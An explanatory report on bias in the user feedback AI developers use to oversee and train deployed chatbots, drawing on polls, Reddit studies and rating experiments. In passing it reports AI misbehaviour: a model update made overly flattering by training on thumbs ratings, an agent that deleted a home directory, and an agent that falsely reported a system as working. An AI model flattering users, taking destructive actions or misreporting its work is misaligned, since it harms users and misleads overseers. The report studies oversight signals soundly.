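# Partisan users and bias in the feedback used to oversee deployed AI models

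## What user feedback do AI developers rely on, and how can it be biased?

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, test a model before release and continue to monitor it afterwards, partly through user feedback. This includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written complaints, and the way people rephrase a question after a bad answer. A *feedback signal* is any such record that a developer uses to find faults, measure quality or train a model. Only a small minority of users deliberately give feedback, such as ratings and complaints, and they aren't a random sample. Some have strong feelings for or against AI, or about the company or the politics they see in the model's answers. If those feelings affect who responds or which answers they call good, the developer gets a skewed picture of the model and may train the next one to reproduce that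 bias.

### The signals and where they go

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, while developers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products distinguishes the two in the same way, though not everyone does.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most familiar form of explicit feedback. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how clicking one in ChatGPT in 2023 opened a text box with tick-boxes for faults such as harmful or untrue answers. Companies use this feedback differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes trying a candidate model on a small number of users and comparing thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns before a full launch. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI also used thumbs data directly in training as a *reward signal*, the score that training pushes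 a model to increase. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

Meta has published the fullest account of how user clicks are used to train a model. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a message and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "implicit" feedback, although users give it deliberately. The researchers collected a million responses, most of them without hearts, and trained a second model to predict how likely any response was to get one. Meta used this predictor to score candidate chatbots on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Over ten past versions, its scores correlated closely with the real rate of hearts (0.95), so Meta could use it to hold back a version that users would like less. The predictor also served as one of three rewards in training, alongside helpfulness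 and safety. Each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, and the prompts for the heart predictor came from real use of Meta's products. The preferences of users who press hearts therefore helped to shape a model that Meta then tested on randomly chosen users, whether or not those users ever press hearts.

Side-by-side preferences are users' choices between two answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public version, where a user types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes before the site reveals which models they were. Hiding the names makes it harder for users to favour a particular company's answers.

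Written reports and flags carry more detail. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ran a contest for reports of risks and harms, with $500 of credit for winners. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that some products have a separate route for legal complaints. In user tests it describes, people used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when an answer was unhelpful. When an answer looked harmful, some skipped the buttons and looked for another way to report it, particularly if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. A developer who looks only at thumbs ratings could therefore miss the most important reports.

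App-store reviews rate the whole product and don't include the conversation that prompted them, so they show users' mood more clearly than specific faults. Volunteer testing happens earlier, when developers invite outsiders to look for bad behaviour (a *red-teaming crowd*) or let keen users try a model before others get it. After the 2025 episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for users "interested in giving us direct feedback prior to launch", so the testers would be self-selected.

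### What each use needs

To find faults through user feedback, developers need reports from a wide range of users. Suppose one user in a million discovers that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. The developer can confirm the fault by running the same question again, whether the person who reported it loves the company or wants it shut down. The bigger problem is when no reports cover a particular language, profession or kind of harm, because more reports from the same sort of person won't fill that gap.

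To measure quality, a developer needs to know what share of answers satisfy users, so the users who give feedback have to resemble those who don't. Comparing two models is somewhat less sensitive to an unrepresentative sample, because the same kinds of users may rate both and the distortion may partly cancel. But a new model can also change who gives feedback. Training needs a representative sample too, because it moves the model toward whatever the raters like on average.

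In its guidance, Microsoft recommends using explicit feedback to evaluate and train a system, but warns that users with moderate views may not give any.

### How few people respond

Vendors' blogs are the main place to find the claim that users give explicit feedback in 1 to 3% of conversations. Better evidence is scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own programmers. They randomly sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests. These users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, in 120 of 6,300 conversations.

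*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports a similarly low rate for Asta, an AI research assistant, and describes its users as "self-selecting". The outlier is BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found that 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those users had come to try out an experiment, and their conversations ran to about 23 messages, so they had many chances to give feedback.

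| Product | Signal | Share that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's internal coding assistant | Thumbs | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Asta | Thumbs | Under 2% of reports |
| Meta AI | Hearts only | About 0.1% of messages |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs | About 4.5% of the bot's messages, 19% of conversations |

So 2% of conversations is a reasonable working figure, though it comes from professionals at a single company. None of these figures measures how often users of a mass-market chatbot click thumbs up or down.

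Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They sought out people who had given feedback, so the survey can't show what share of users give feedback, but it offers some hints about who does. Daily users were more likely to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. Among the 78 who had never given feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could, so a lack of feedback doesn't always mean users are satisfied.

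### Reading the conversation instead

Because clicks are rare, some developers look for feedback in what people type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, with roughly seven negative signals for every positive one. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counts corrections and rephrasings as well as open praise or annoyance, and reports far more feedback, in 454 and 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in two public collections.

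Users don't have to decide to take part, which removes one source of error, but others remain. A third of the conversations in Google's logs contained only one request, so a user who gave up in disgust after one answer left no sign of dissatisfaction. A blunt person will also seem unhappier than a polite one.

Whether developers should train on this material is disputed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the same two collections and found the signal noisy. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found users thanking the model for doing things it should have refused to do. They therefore focused on complaints, and had a stronger model rewrite each answer that had drawn one, once using the complaint and once using only the original question. They then trained two small models on the rewrites. On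 a benchmark of short questions, training on the rewrites that used the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons and made no real difference in the other. On a benchmark of longer, harder requests, it gave worse results in all four, in one case a score of 32 against 52.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user complaints help models fix errors but that AI judges often miss the improvement. They planted 2,000 small errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital condition, and asked models to repair them with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. Gains were similar on 1,000 real complaints. But when an AI judge compared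 the two repairs without seeing the complaint, it favoured the one made without it in three of four settings. In real cases where only the repair made with the complaint had addressed it, the judge chose that repair 34% of the time for the larger model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a judge tends to overlook errors that a similar model couldn't fix without the complaint, and rewards polish instead.

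The evidence from planted errors is strong, since the researchers knew what was wrong and human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdicts. The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Human agreement with the verdicts was low there (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and an answer counted as "fixed" if it did what the user had asked, even if the user was mistaken or pushing an agenda. The researchers had also filtered out about half of the real complaints as matters of personal taste, and they trained no models, so the losses that Liu and colleagues saw on harder requests remain only partly explained. Complaints probably do contain information about faults that a model would not find by itself. This supports using complaints to find faults, but gives much less support for training on all of them.

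### Selection, judgement and strategy

Take one wrong answer. A chatbot tells 1,000 people that Australia was the first country to let women vote in national elections. (It was New Zealand, in 1893.)

*Selection bias* is error caused by differences between people who respond and people who don't. Suppose 1,000 users see the same mistaken answer. The 100 who dislike AI report mistakes one time in ten, and the other 900 do so one time in a hundred. The developer receives 19 complaints, ten of them from the 100 who dislike AI. If those 100 instead admired AI and never reported mistakes, the developer would receive nine. Statisticians call data like this *missing not at random* when the chance that a rating is absent depends on what the rating would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbots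 as missing not at random because they think unhappy users click more often than happy ones.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend over a year in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Conversations in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions became more common, but the researchers couldn't tell whether use of Claude had changed or only the mix of people rating it. As models improve, fewer users submit complaints about plain mistakes, so conversations rated for other reasons make up a larger share of the total.

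*Judgement bias* is error that arises because people with different attitudes rate the same output differently. Suppose two readers notice the slip about Australia. One thinks the rest of the answer was excellent and clicks thumbs-up, while the other clicks thumbs-down and writes that the AI invents history. Persuading all 1,000 users to respond would remove the selection bias but not this judgement bias. When Xu and colleagues showed BlenderBot messages to outside raters, a majority rated as "good" 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports closer agreement in an earlier check on a smaller version of the bot, where outside raters agreed with 79% of dislikes. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement came from differing attitudes, because users knew what they had wanted and outside raters had to guess.

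*Strategic reporting* means rating or flagging to change an outcome rather than to describe an experience. A user might click thumbs-up on an answer they know is wrong to help a favourite company. Another might mark down every answer for a week, right or wrong, because they object to a contract the company has signed. Liu and colleagues found a real case with a different motive, in which users praised a model to coax it into further harmful tasks.

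### Enthusiasts, skeptics and partisan users

An *enthusiast* is a user with a settled favourable attitude to AI or to a particular model or company. A *skeptic* has a settled unfavourable attitude and may or may not use the AI in question. One person can be both. For example, a programmer who strongly prefers Claude may treat each ChatGPT error as confirmation of their low opinion of OpenAI, so asking people how they feel about "AI" would miss part of what influences their ratings. A *partisan user* is an enthusiast, a skeptic or a political loyalist whose reports depend on that attitude as well as on the model's output. Those reports may be true or false.

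Skeptics who avoid chatbots leave no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. As Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, ChatGPT's interface accepts feedback only from someone who has just prompted it. Developers hear from those skeptics through other channels, such as public posts, and the ratings overrepresent people who at least find the product worth opening. The size of this bias is hard to know, because none of the thumbs counts above includes information on what the raters thought of AI.

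## What do AI enthusiasts and AI skeptics each report?

Skeptics of AI far outnumber enthusiasts among American adults. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 of them in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. But frequent users view AI much more favourably than people who avoid it, so the people who can rate a chatbot's answers have a different mix of attitudes from the public. The best evidence on what each group says comes from polls and Reddit posts. Neither shows who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they are only indirect evidence about product feedback.

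The size of each group also depends on the question asked. In early October 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found Americans almost evenly split, with 46% favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable. About a week later, Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, and 57% said AI was bad for society, while half said it was good for them personally. Some people apparently hold both opinions, and it's unclear which would affect how they rate an answer.

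### Attitudes and use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 what effect AI would have on the United States over ten years. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups the answers by how often people had used AI in the past month.

| Use of AI in the past month | Share of adults | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
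|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Once to a few times | 45% | 14% | 40% |
| Many times or almost daily | 34% | 29% | 29% |
| All adults | 100% | 18% | 39% |

Most of the others expected equal amounts of good and harm. Pessimists outnumber optimists two to one among the public, but the two groups are the same size among heavy users. If heavy users also leave more ratings, as Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users tentatively suggested, then a disproportionate share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes from the third of the population most favourable to AI.

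Most skeptics have tried AI, though. Combining the size of each group with its answers, about two-thirds of those who expected a "very negative" effect had used AI in the past month. The pattern is clearest among people under 30, of whom only 15% were non-users, yet 47% expected a negative effect and 11% a positive one. Enthusiasts are more concentrated in a single usage group, since about 70% of those who expected a "very positive" effect were heavy users. The poll can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who dislike it stay away.

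The main difference between heavy users and non-users is that heavy users see more benefits. In the same survey, 44% of heavy users and 14% of non-users expected AI to improve education. But 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected it to damage privacy, and the two groups' answers about jobs were just as close. So there's little reason to think heavy users would overlook a privacy fault because they like the product.

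Skeptics are not mostly uninformed about AI, at least by their own account. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that people who felt they knew the subject held stronger views in both directions. Of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, 50% were very concerned about it and 12% very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew "hardly anything".

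Attitudes toward AI are only moderately stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's overall effect was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. If a developer labelled users as enthusiasts or skeptics, some of those labels would be wrong a few months later.

### How partisan is AI?

Polls seem to disagree about which party is more worried about AI. According to the Pew figures reproduced in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), the parties were equally worried in June 2025, after several years in which Republicans had worried more. By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point gap between the parties on whether AI's risks are very serious. Labow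 (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a 22-point gap on the speed of development, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a 16-point gap on AI's effect on society.

| Statement | Date of poll | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
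| I can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | March 2026 | 79% | 77% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | March 2026 | 59% | 52% |
| I'm very concerned about AI | March 2026 | 49% | 28% |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
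| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63% | 47% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. All three March questions come from one Quinnipiac poll, yet the gap between the parties ranges from 2 points to 21. Democrats and Republicans differ most when a question is about regulation, speed or how serious the danger is, and least when it's about their own lives.

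Timing explains less, at least within 2026. Annenberg asked two of its questions in both February–March and June–July. The gap on AI's overall effect went from 7 points to 5, and the gap on regulation went from 24 to 22. The regulation gap was as large in the spring as the widest gaps in the autumn polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) nevertheless argued that demand for regulation wasn't a partisan issue, because majorities in both parties wanted more of it. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. AI regulation divided the parties least, but the gap was still 65 points.

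Over a longer period, opinion does seem to have changed, particularly about the companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of well-known American firms. In 2024, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios reported that this gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026, while the gap for Anthropic was 1 point. By then, Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models.

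Quinnipiac's question on trust is probably the most relevant to feedback, because it's the closest to what someone decides when rating an answer, and Democrats and Republicans barely differ on it. Party loyalty seems more likely to affect ratings when users are thinking about the company than when they're checking a fact. Members of both parties also use AI about equally. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans hadn't used it in the past month, so the lack of ratings from non-users shouldn't by itself tilt a chatbot's ratings toward either party.

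### What the two camps write about

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Fifteen communities oppose AI, four defend it and two host debates between the two sides. The other four, which include r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, discuss AI in general.

The researchers removed deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words, then had a language model label the rest. A post counted as toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would likely make a reader leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI product didn't count unless it became insulting.

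By this measure, 30.0% of posts in the 21 communities built around the conflict were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general communities. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while in anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it. In the general communities, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies.

The gap between 30.0% and 4.4% is too large for labelling errors to explain. On 766 posts that three people had also labelled, the model missed 24 of 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. It confused the two sides in only five of the 88 toxic posts it caught. But the gap doesn't show that strong views make people ruder, because the communities also differ in size, topic and moderation, and a forum set up for argument will attract people who want to argue.

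The differences between the two camps are less reliable. Pro-AI communities had a higher toxicity rate than anti-AI ones (35.6% against 29.1%), but one community, r/DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts. The other three pro-AI communities had a combined rate of just under 10%. The three largest anti-AI communities mostly attacked people, while smaller ones such as r/clankers mostly attacked the AI.

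A developer looking for faults would therefore have to sift through a lot of quarrelling in these communities. The 70% of posts that weren't toxic may well contain useful complaints, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many described a specific fault.

The researchers found a few cases of strategic reporting. They read all 25 posts about harassing or pressuring the other side, 12 from pro-AI communities and 13 from anti-AI communities. Five of the pro-AI posts proposed a concrete step, such as reporting AI's opponents to Reddit's administrators or voting as a group. Five of the anti-AI posts described one, such as reporting AI-generated images as spam or reposting AI-generated videos so that copyright detection would catch them. The remaining posts complained of harassment or vented anger.

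Ten posts is a tiny share of the 166,045 in the polarized communities, though it's certainly an undercount. The researchers found them with a keyword search built around the names of software tools, which missed most actions that didn't involve one. The posts show only what people proposed or said they had done, but they do show that people on both sides are willing to misuse a reporting button against each other. None of the examples Zhang and colleagues describe involves rating a chatbot's answers, so there's no evidence here that either camp misuses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the same way.

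### What people complain about

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for posts about harm rather than hostility. The researchers, most of them at Google, started with 5.7 million Reddit posts from 1,000 communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, derived 12 categories from them, and assigned each post to one or more categories.

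| Category | Share of posts | Most common complaint within it |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| False or inaccurate output | 16% | Ignoring instructions |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical failures | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform rules and moderation | 14% | Filters that block harmless content |
| Privacy | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
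| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Algorithms that manage gig workers |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job losses |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 9% | Faulty smart devices and robots |
| Deception and fake media | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Security | 2% | Tricking a model into unsafe behaviour |
| Copyright and creative work | 2% | Copying artists' styles |

These shares are rough. When two researchers checked 100 of the model's decisions, about three in ten of the posts it had picked out were not about AI harm. The frustration category is also inflated, because someone who loses work to a crash is usually frustrated as well. The 575,000 posts can't show how common harm is, since the researchers chose the communities where such posts were most frequent.

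Rowe and colleagues didn't record whether each author liked or disliked AI. The posts themselves still suggest what different kinds of people notice.

Critics tend to object to AI being used at all, or to being involved without a choice, and they can't convey such objections by giving an individual answer a thumbs-down. One patient didn't want a doctor's AI note-taker in the room and feared errors in the medical record, but worried that refusing would annoy the staff. Another person wanted to replace a smart speaker that had begun to comment on the emotion in their voice. Others were angry to learn that companies had trained models on their posts or emails.

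Only 2% of the harm posts are about copyright and creative work, which is surprising because several of the anti-AI communities in Zhang and colleagues' study are devoted to art. One possible reason is that Rowe and colleagues excluded posts shorter than 50 words. More than half of all posts in the polarized communities that Zhang and colleagues studied had fewer than five words of text, often because they consisted of an image or a link, so a text-based search will miss complaints from groups that communicate mostly through images.

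Heavy users report faults that casual users would seldom run into, because the faults appear only with long or demanding use. One came back to find that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another was told repeatedly that a system was connected and working, then tested it and found that the agent had never set up part of it. A third asked a coding assistant about one project and received passwords and internal addresses that seemed to belong to someone else's. About 21,000 posts describe models losing track of earlier conversation, and about 13,000 describe unexpected bills. Developers can investigate many of these reports directly.

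Users who are attached to a model complain when it changes. Rowe and colleagues classified about 8,500 posts, 1.5% of the total, as grief over AI companions that a company had withdrawn or altered. More than half came from three communities: r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT. The largest spikes came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first removed the older GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good despite a user campaign to keep it. Smaller spikes followed changes at Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Some users wrote as if someone had died. Others said they had no illusions about having an AI friend, but missed the old model's tone and wanted to be able to choose it.

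An attached user can accurately describe what has changed and still be a poor judge of whether the new model is better. Besides the grief posts, there are about 19,000 on addiction to AI or over-reliance on it, and some of the people who wrote them may be struggling to give up the same warmth that grieving users miss.

### Faults that nobody reports

People rarely complain about some faults, whatever they think of AI. More than 70% of the posts in Rowe and colleagues' collection concern harm to the person posting, so the harm has to be something that person can notice and trace to AI. The user whose agent falsely reported success found out only by testing the system. Someone who didn't test it would have had nothing to report, and might have clicked thumbs-up. The same goes for a plausible wrong answer that a user never checks, or for the gradual distortion of users' beliefs, which Sharma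 and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude.

Other faults can't be seen in any single case. If an automated system rejects a job applicant within minutes, the applicant can suspect unfair treatment but can't compare the decision with thousands of others. Only about 1% of the posts concern a system treating demographic groups differently, probably mostly because such treatment is hard to see, not because it is rare.

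Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with a list of 24 AI risks that experts had compiled at MIT. Their categories fully covered 13 of the risks, partly covered eight and missed three. The three missing risks included the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. The categories included cyberattacks but not weapons development. A few posts mentioned such subjects, but too few to form a category. Critics who worry a great deal about the concentration of power might have no incident to describe.

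### From forum posts to thumbs

Reddit posts are a poor guide to who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Writing 50 words in public also takes more effort than clicking a button, and people who post may be looking for sympathy or advice. Complaints that are common on Reddit could therefore be rare in product feedback, or the reverse.

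Some of the complaints couldn't reach a developer through thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Nearly 20,000 posts are about companies wrongly banning users or locking them out of their accounts, which leaves them unable to rate answers. Rejected job applicants and the targets of deepfakes may never have used the product that harmed them. Rowe and colleagues argue for monitoring social media partly because a product's own logs don't record harm to third parties.

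The largest group missing from user feedback is people who don't use chatbots. Estimates of its size vary with the definition. Annenberg found that 21% of adults hadn't used or interacted with AI of any kind in the past month, and in Quinnipiac's poll 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center (2026) reports a higher figure, 51%, for adults who don't use chatbots at all, which is the most relevant estimate for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot.

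Getting more users to respond won't add feedback from non-users. Some non-users may leave feedback in the app stores, where ChatGPT received a wave of one-star reviews. But a developer would have to ask non-users directly to learn why they stay away, or how an employer's or doctor's use of AI has affected them.

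## Do enthusiasts and skeptics rate the same answer differently?

People who like AI usually rate the same AI-written text higher than skeptics do, but not by much. The gap ranges from barely detectable to about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. Political loyalty also shifts ratings, although Democrats and Republicans agree about AI answers more than one might expect. These experiments ask every participant for a rating, so they separate bias in how people judge answers from bias in who chooses to rate them. None recorded thumbs-up clicks on a real chatbot.

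### Expectations set by the researcher

Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University reported an early experiment on this question in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

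Of the people given the favourable description, that the chatbot cared, 88% believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the hostile one. The favourable group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice higher, so one sentence of praise was enough to raise ratings. A sentence of warning is probably a poor substitute for real skepticism, since most people who heard it didn't believe it.

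Although the chatbots were identical, people who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly, and the difference grew as they talked. The effects were also larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have accurately reflected better conversations. The same could happen with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An enthusiast and a skeptic who ask a chatbot for the same help may get different answers because of how they ask, so a developer who compares their ratings may not be comparing ratings of the same answer.

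In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment on political persuasion with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favourable to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

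Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest warning. The latter group also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations.

As a rough conversion to thumbs-up clicks, suppose half of the unwarned users would click thumbs-up, ratings follow a bell curve, and everyone clicks at the same level of satisfaction. A drop of 0.31 standard deviations would then mean that 38% of warned users click thumbs-up. This probably overstates the drop to expect in quality ratings, because participants rated persuasiveness, not quality, and the warned group really was less persuaded. The warned group also wrote and argued more, so here too the conversations differed.

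DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warning had a larger effect on strong partisans, people who distrusted the other party, or people who already distrusted AI. This makes the problem harder to fix by discounting ratings from a few strong partisans. A well-publicized accusation of political bias could lower ordinary users' ratings even if the model hasn't changed.

### Attitudes people already hold

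Researchers can't randomly assign a settled attitude, so other experiments measure it and vary what people believe about who wrote the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup. Humans wrote 50 of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other 50, but the label participants saw did not depend on who had actually written the text.

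In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no clear difference to ratings of quality. But nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions, which suggests that many hadn't taken in the label. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page, and an AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.26 standard deviations. By the same rough conversion as before, that would reduce thumbs-up clicks from 50% to 40%. The difference between the texts was larger, with GPT-4's advice scoring 0.53 standard deviations higher than the human advice, whatever the label.

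Participants also rated their agreement with four favourable statements about AI, such as that it would improve their lives. In both experiments, people with more favourable attitudes gave higher ratings for quality and empathy. Festor and colleagues call the effect modest and statistically significant, but do not report its size.

The result doesn't show that enthusiasts inflate their ratings of AI products, because it covers all the texts together, including human advice labeled as human, where an opinion of AI ought to be irrelevant. The attitude and quality questions both asked people how much they agreed with a statement, and some people agree with more statements than others. Participants also answered the attitude questions last, so enjoying the advice could have improved their opinion of AI.

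Another result from the first experiment may matter more to developers. Differences between raters accounted for 29% of the variation in quality ratings, while differences between texts accounted for 19%. A single rating therefore depends at least as much on the rater as on the text, and attitude to AI is only one of the reasons people rate generously or harshly.

A German experiment controls better for generous raters because each person judged both AI and humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 adults six descriptions each of tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. In three descriptions AI would do the task, and in the other three people would. Participants then rated how fair, trustworthy and open to different views the discussion would be.

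On average, people rated quality 0.29 points lower when AI did the task. That penalty shrank by 0.10 for each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits, and grew by 0.14 for each extra point on a scale of its perceived risks. By these figures, someone who rated AI's benefits one standard deviation above average and its risks one standard deviation below average would not mark AI down. Someone equally far from average in the other direction would mark it down by about 0.61 points, nearly half the standard deviation in quality ratings (1.29).

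Neither general feelings about technology nor experience with AI changed the penalty for quality. A developer therefore couldn't identify the harsher raters by how often they use AI, and would have to ask them what they think of it.

The weakness of this experiment is that participants saw no AI output. They had to imagine how well an AI would do, so they had little to go on except their opinions. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025), 297 people each saw ten passages that an AI tool appeared to continue on screen. The researchers had prepared the text in advance and varied only how it appeared, for example slowly, quickly or backwards.

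Attitudes toward AI had little effect on ratings. People who strongly agreed that AI is helpful found the text more comfortable to read and the tool more human-like, and people who thought AI could be creative on its own also rated the text's quality higher. But the attitude effects whose sizes Zhou and colleagues report explained about 1% of the variation in ratings or less. Seeing AI as a positive force in the world had no detectable effect on comfort or human-likeness. By comparison, the way the text appeared on screen explained about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, though it didn't change what the text said.

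Even these small effects are uncertain. The researchers hadn't planned the attitude analysis in advance, and their test treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes weak evidence look stronger. Also, 91% of participants had already used an AI writing assistant, so the sample probably contained few people who refuse to use one.

Attitudes may matter most when people have little else to judge by, which would reconcile the German and American results. This is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways. If it's right, attitudes should have less effect on ratings of code that users can run than on ratings of medical advice that they can't check.

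Knowing a lot about AI isn't the same as liking it, and the evidence is mixed on whether it protects people against label effects. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to rate the supposed author of a text, then told them what share of it AI had written and asked again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness and competence fell further as that share rose, but fell less among people who were more skilled with AI. But in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels affected how participants judged flawed arguments even though they were highly familiar with AI.

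### Political loyalty

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the political slant of 24 AI models' answers to 30 questions about disputed policies, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning.

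The parties disagreed mainly about how far the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Members of both parties ranked xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, even though Elon Musk owned xAI and the company advertised its models as unbiased. If people had judged only by loyalty, Democrats would have had little reason to call the answers left-leaning.

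In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models, and Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats did. When an answer leaned toward one party, members of that party rated its quality higher than others did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

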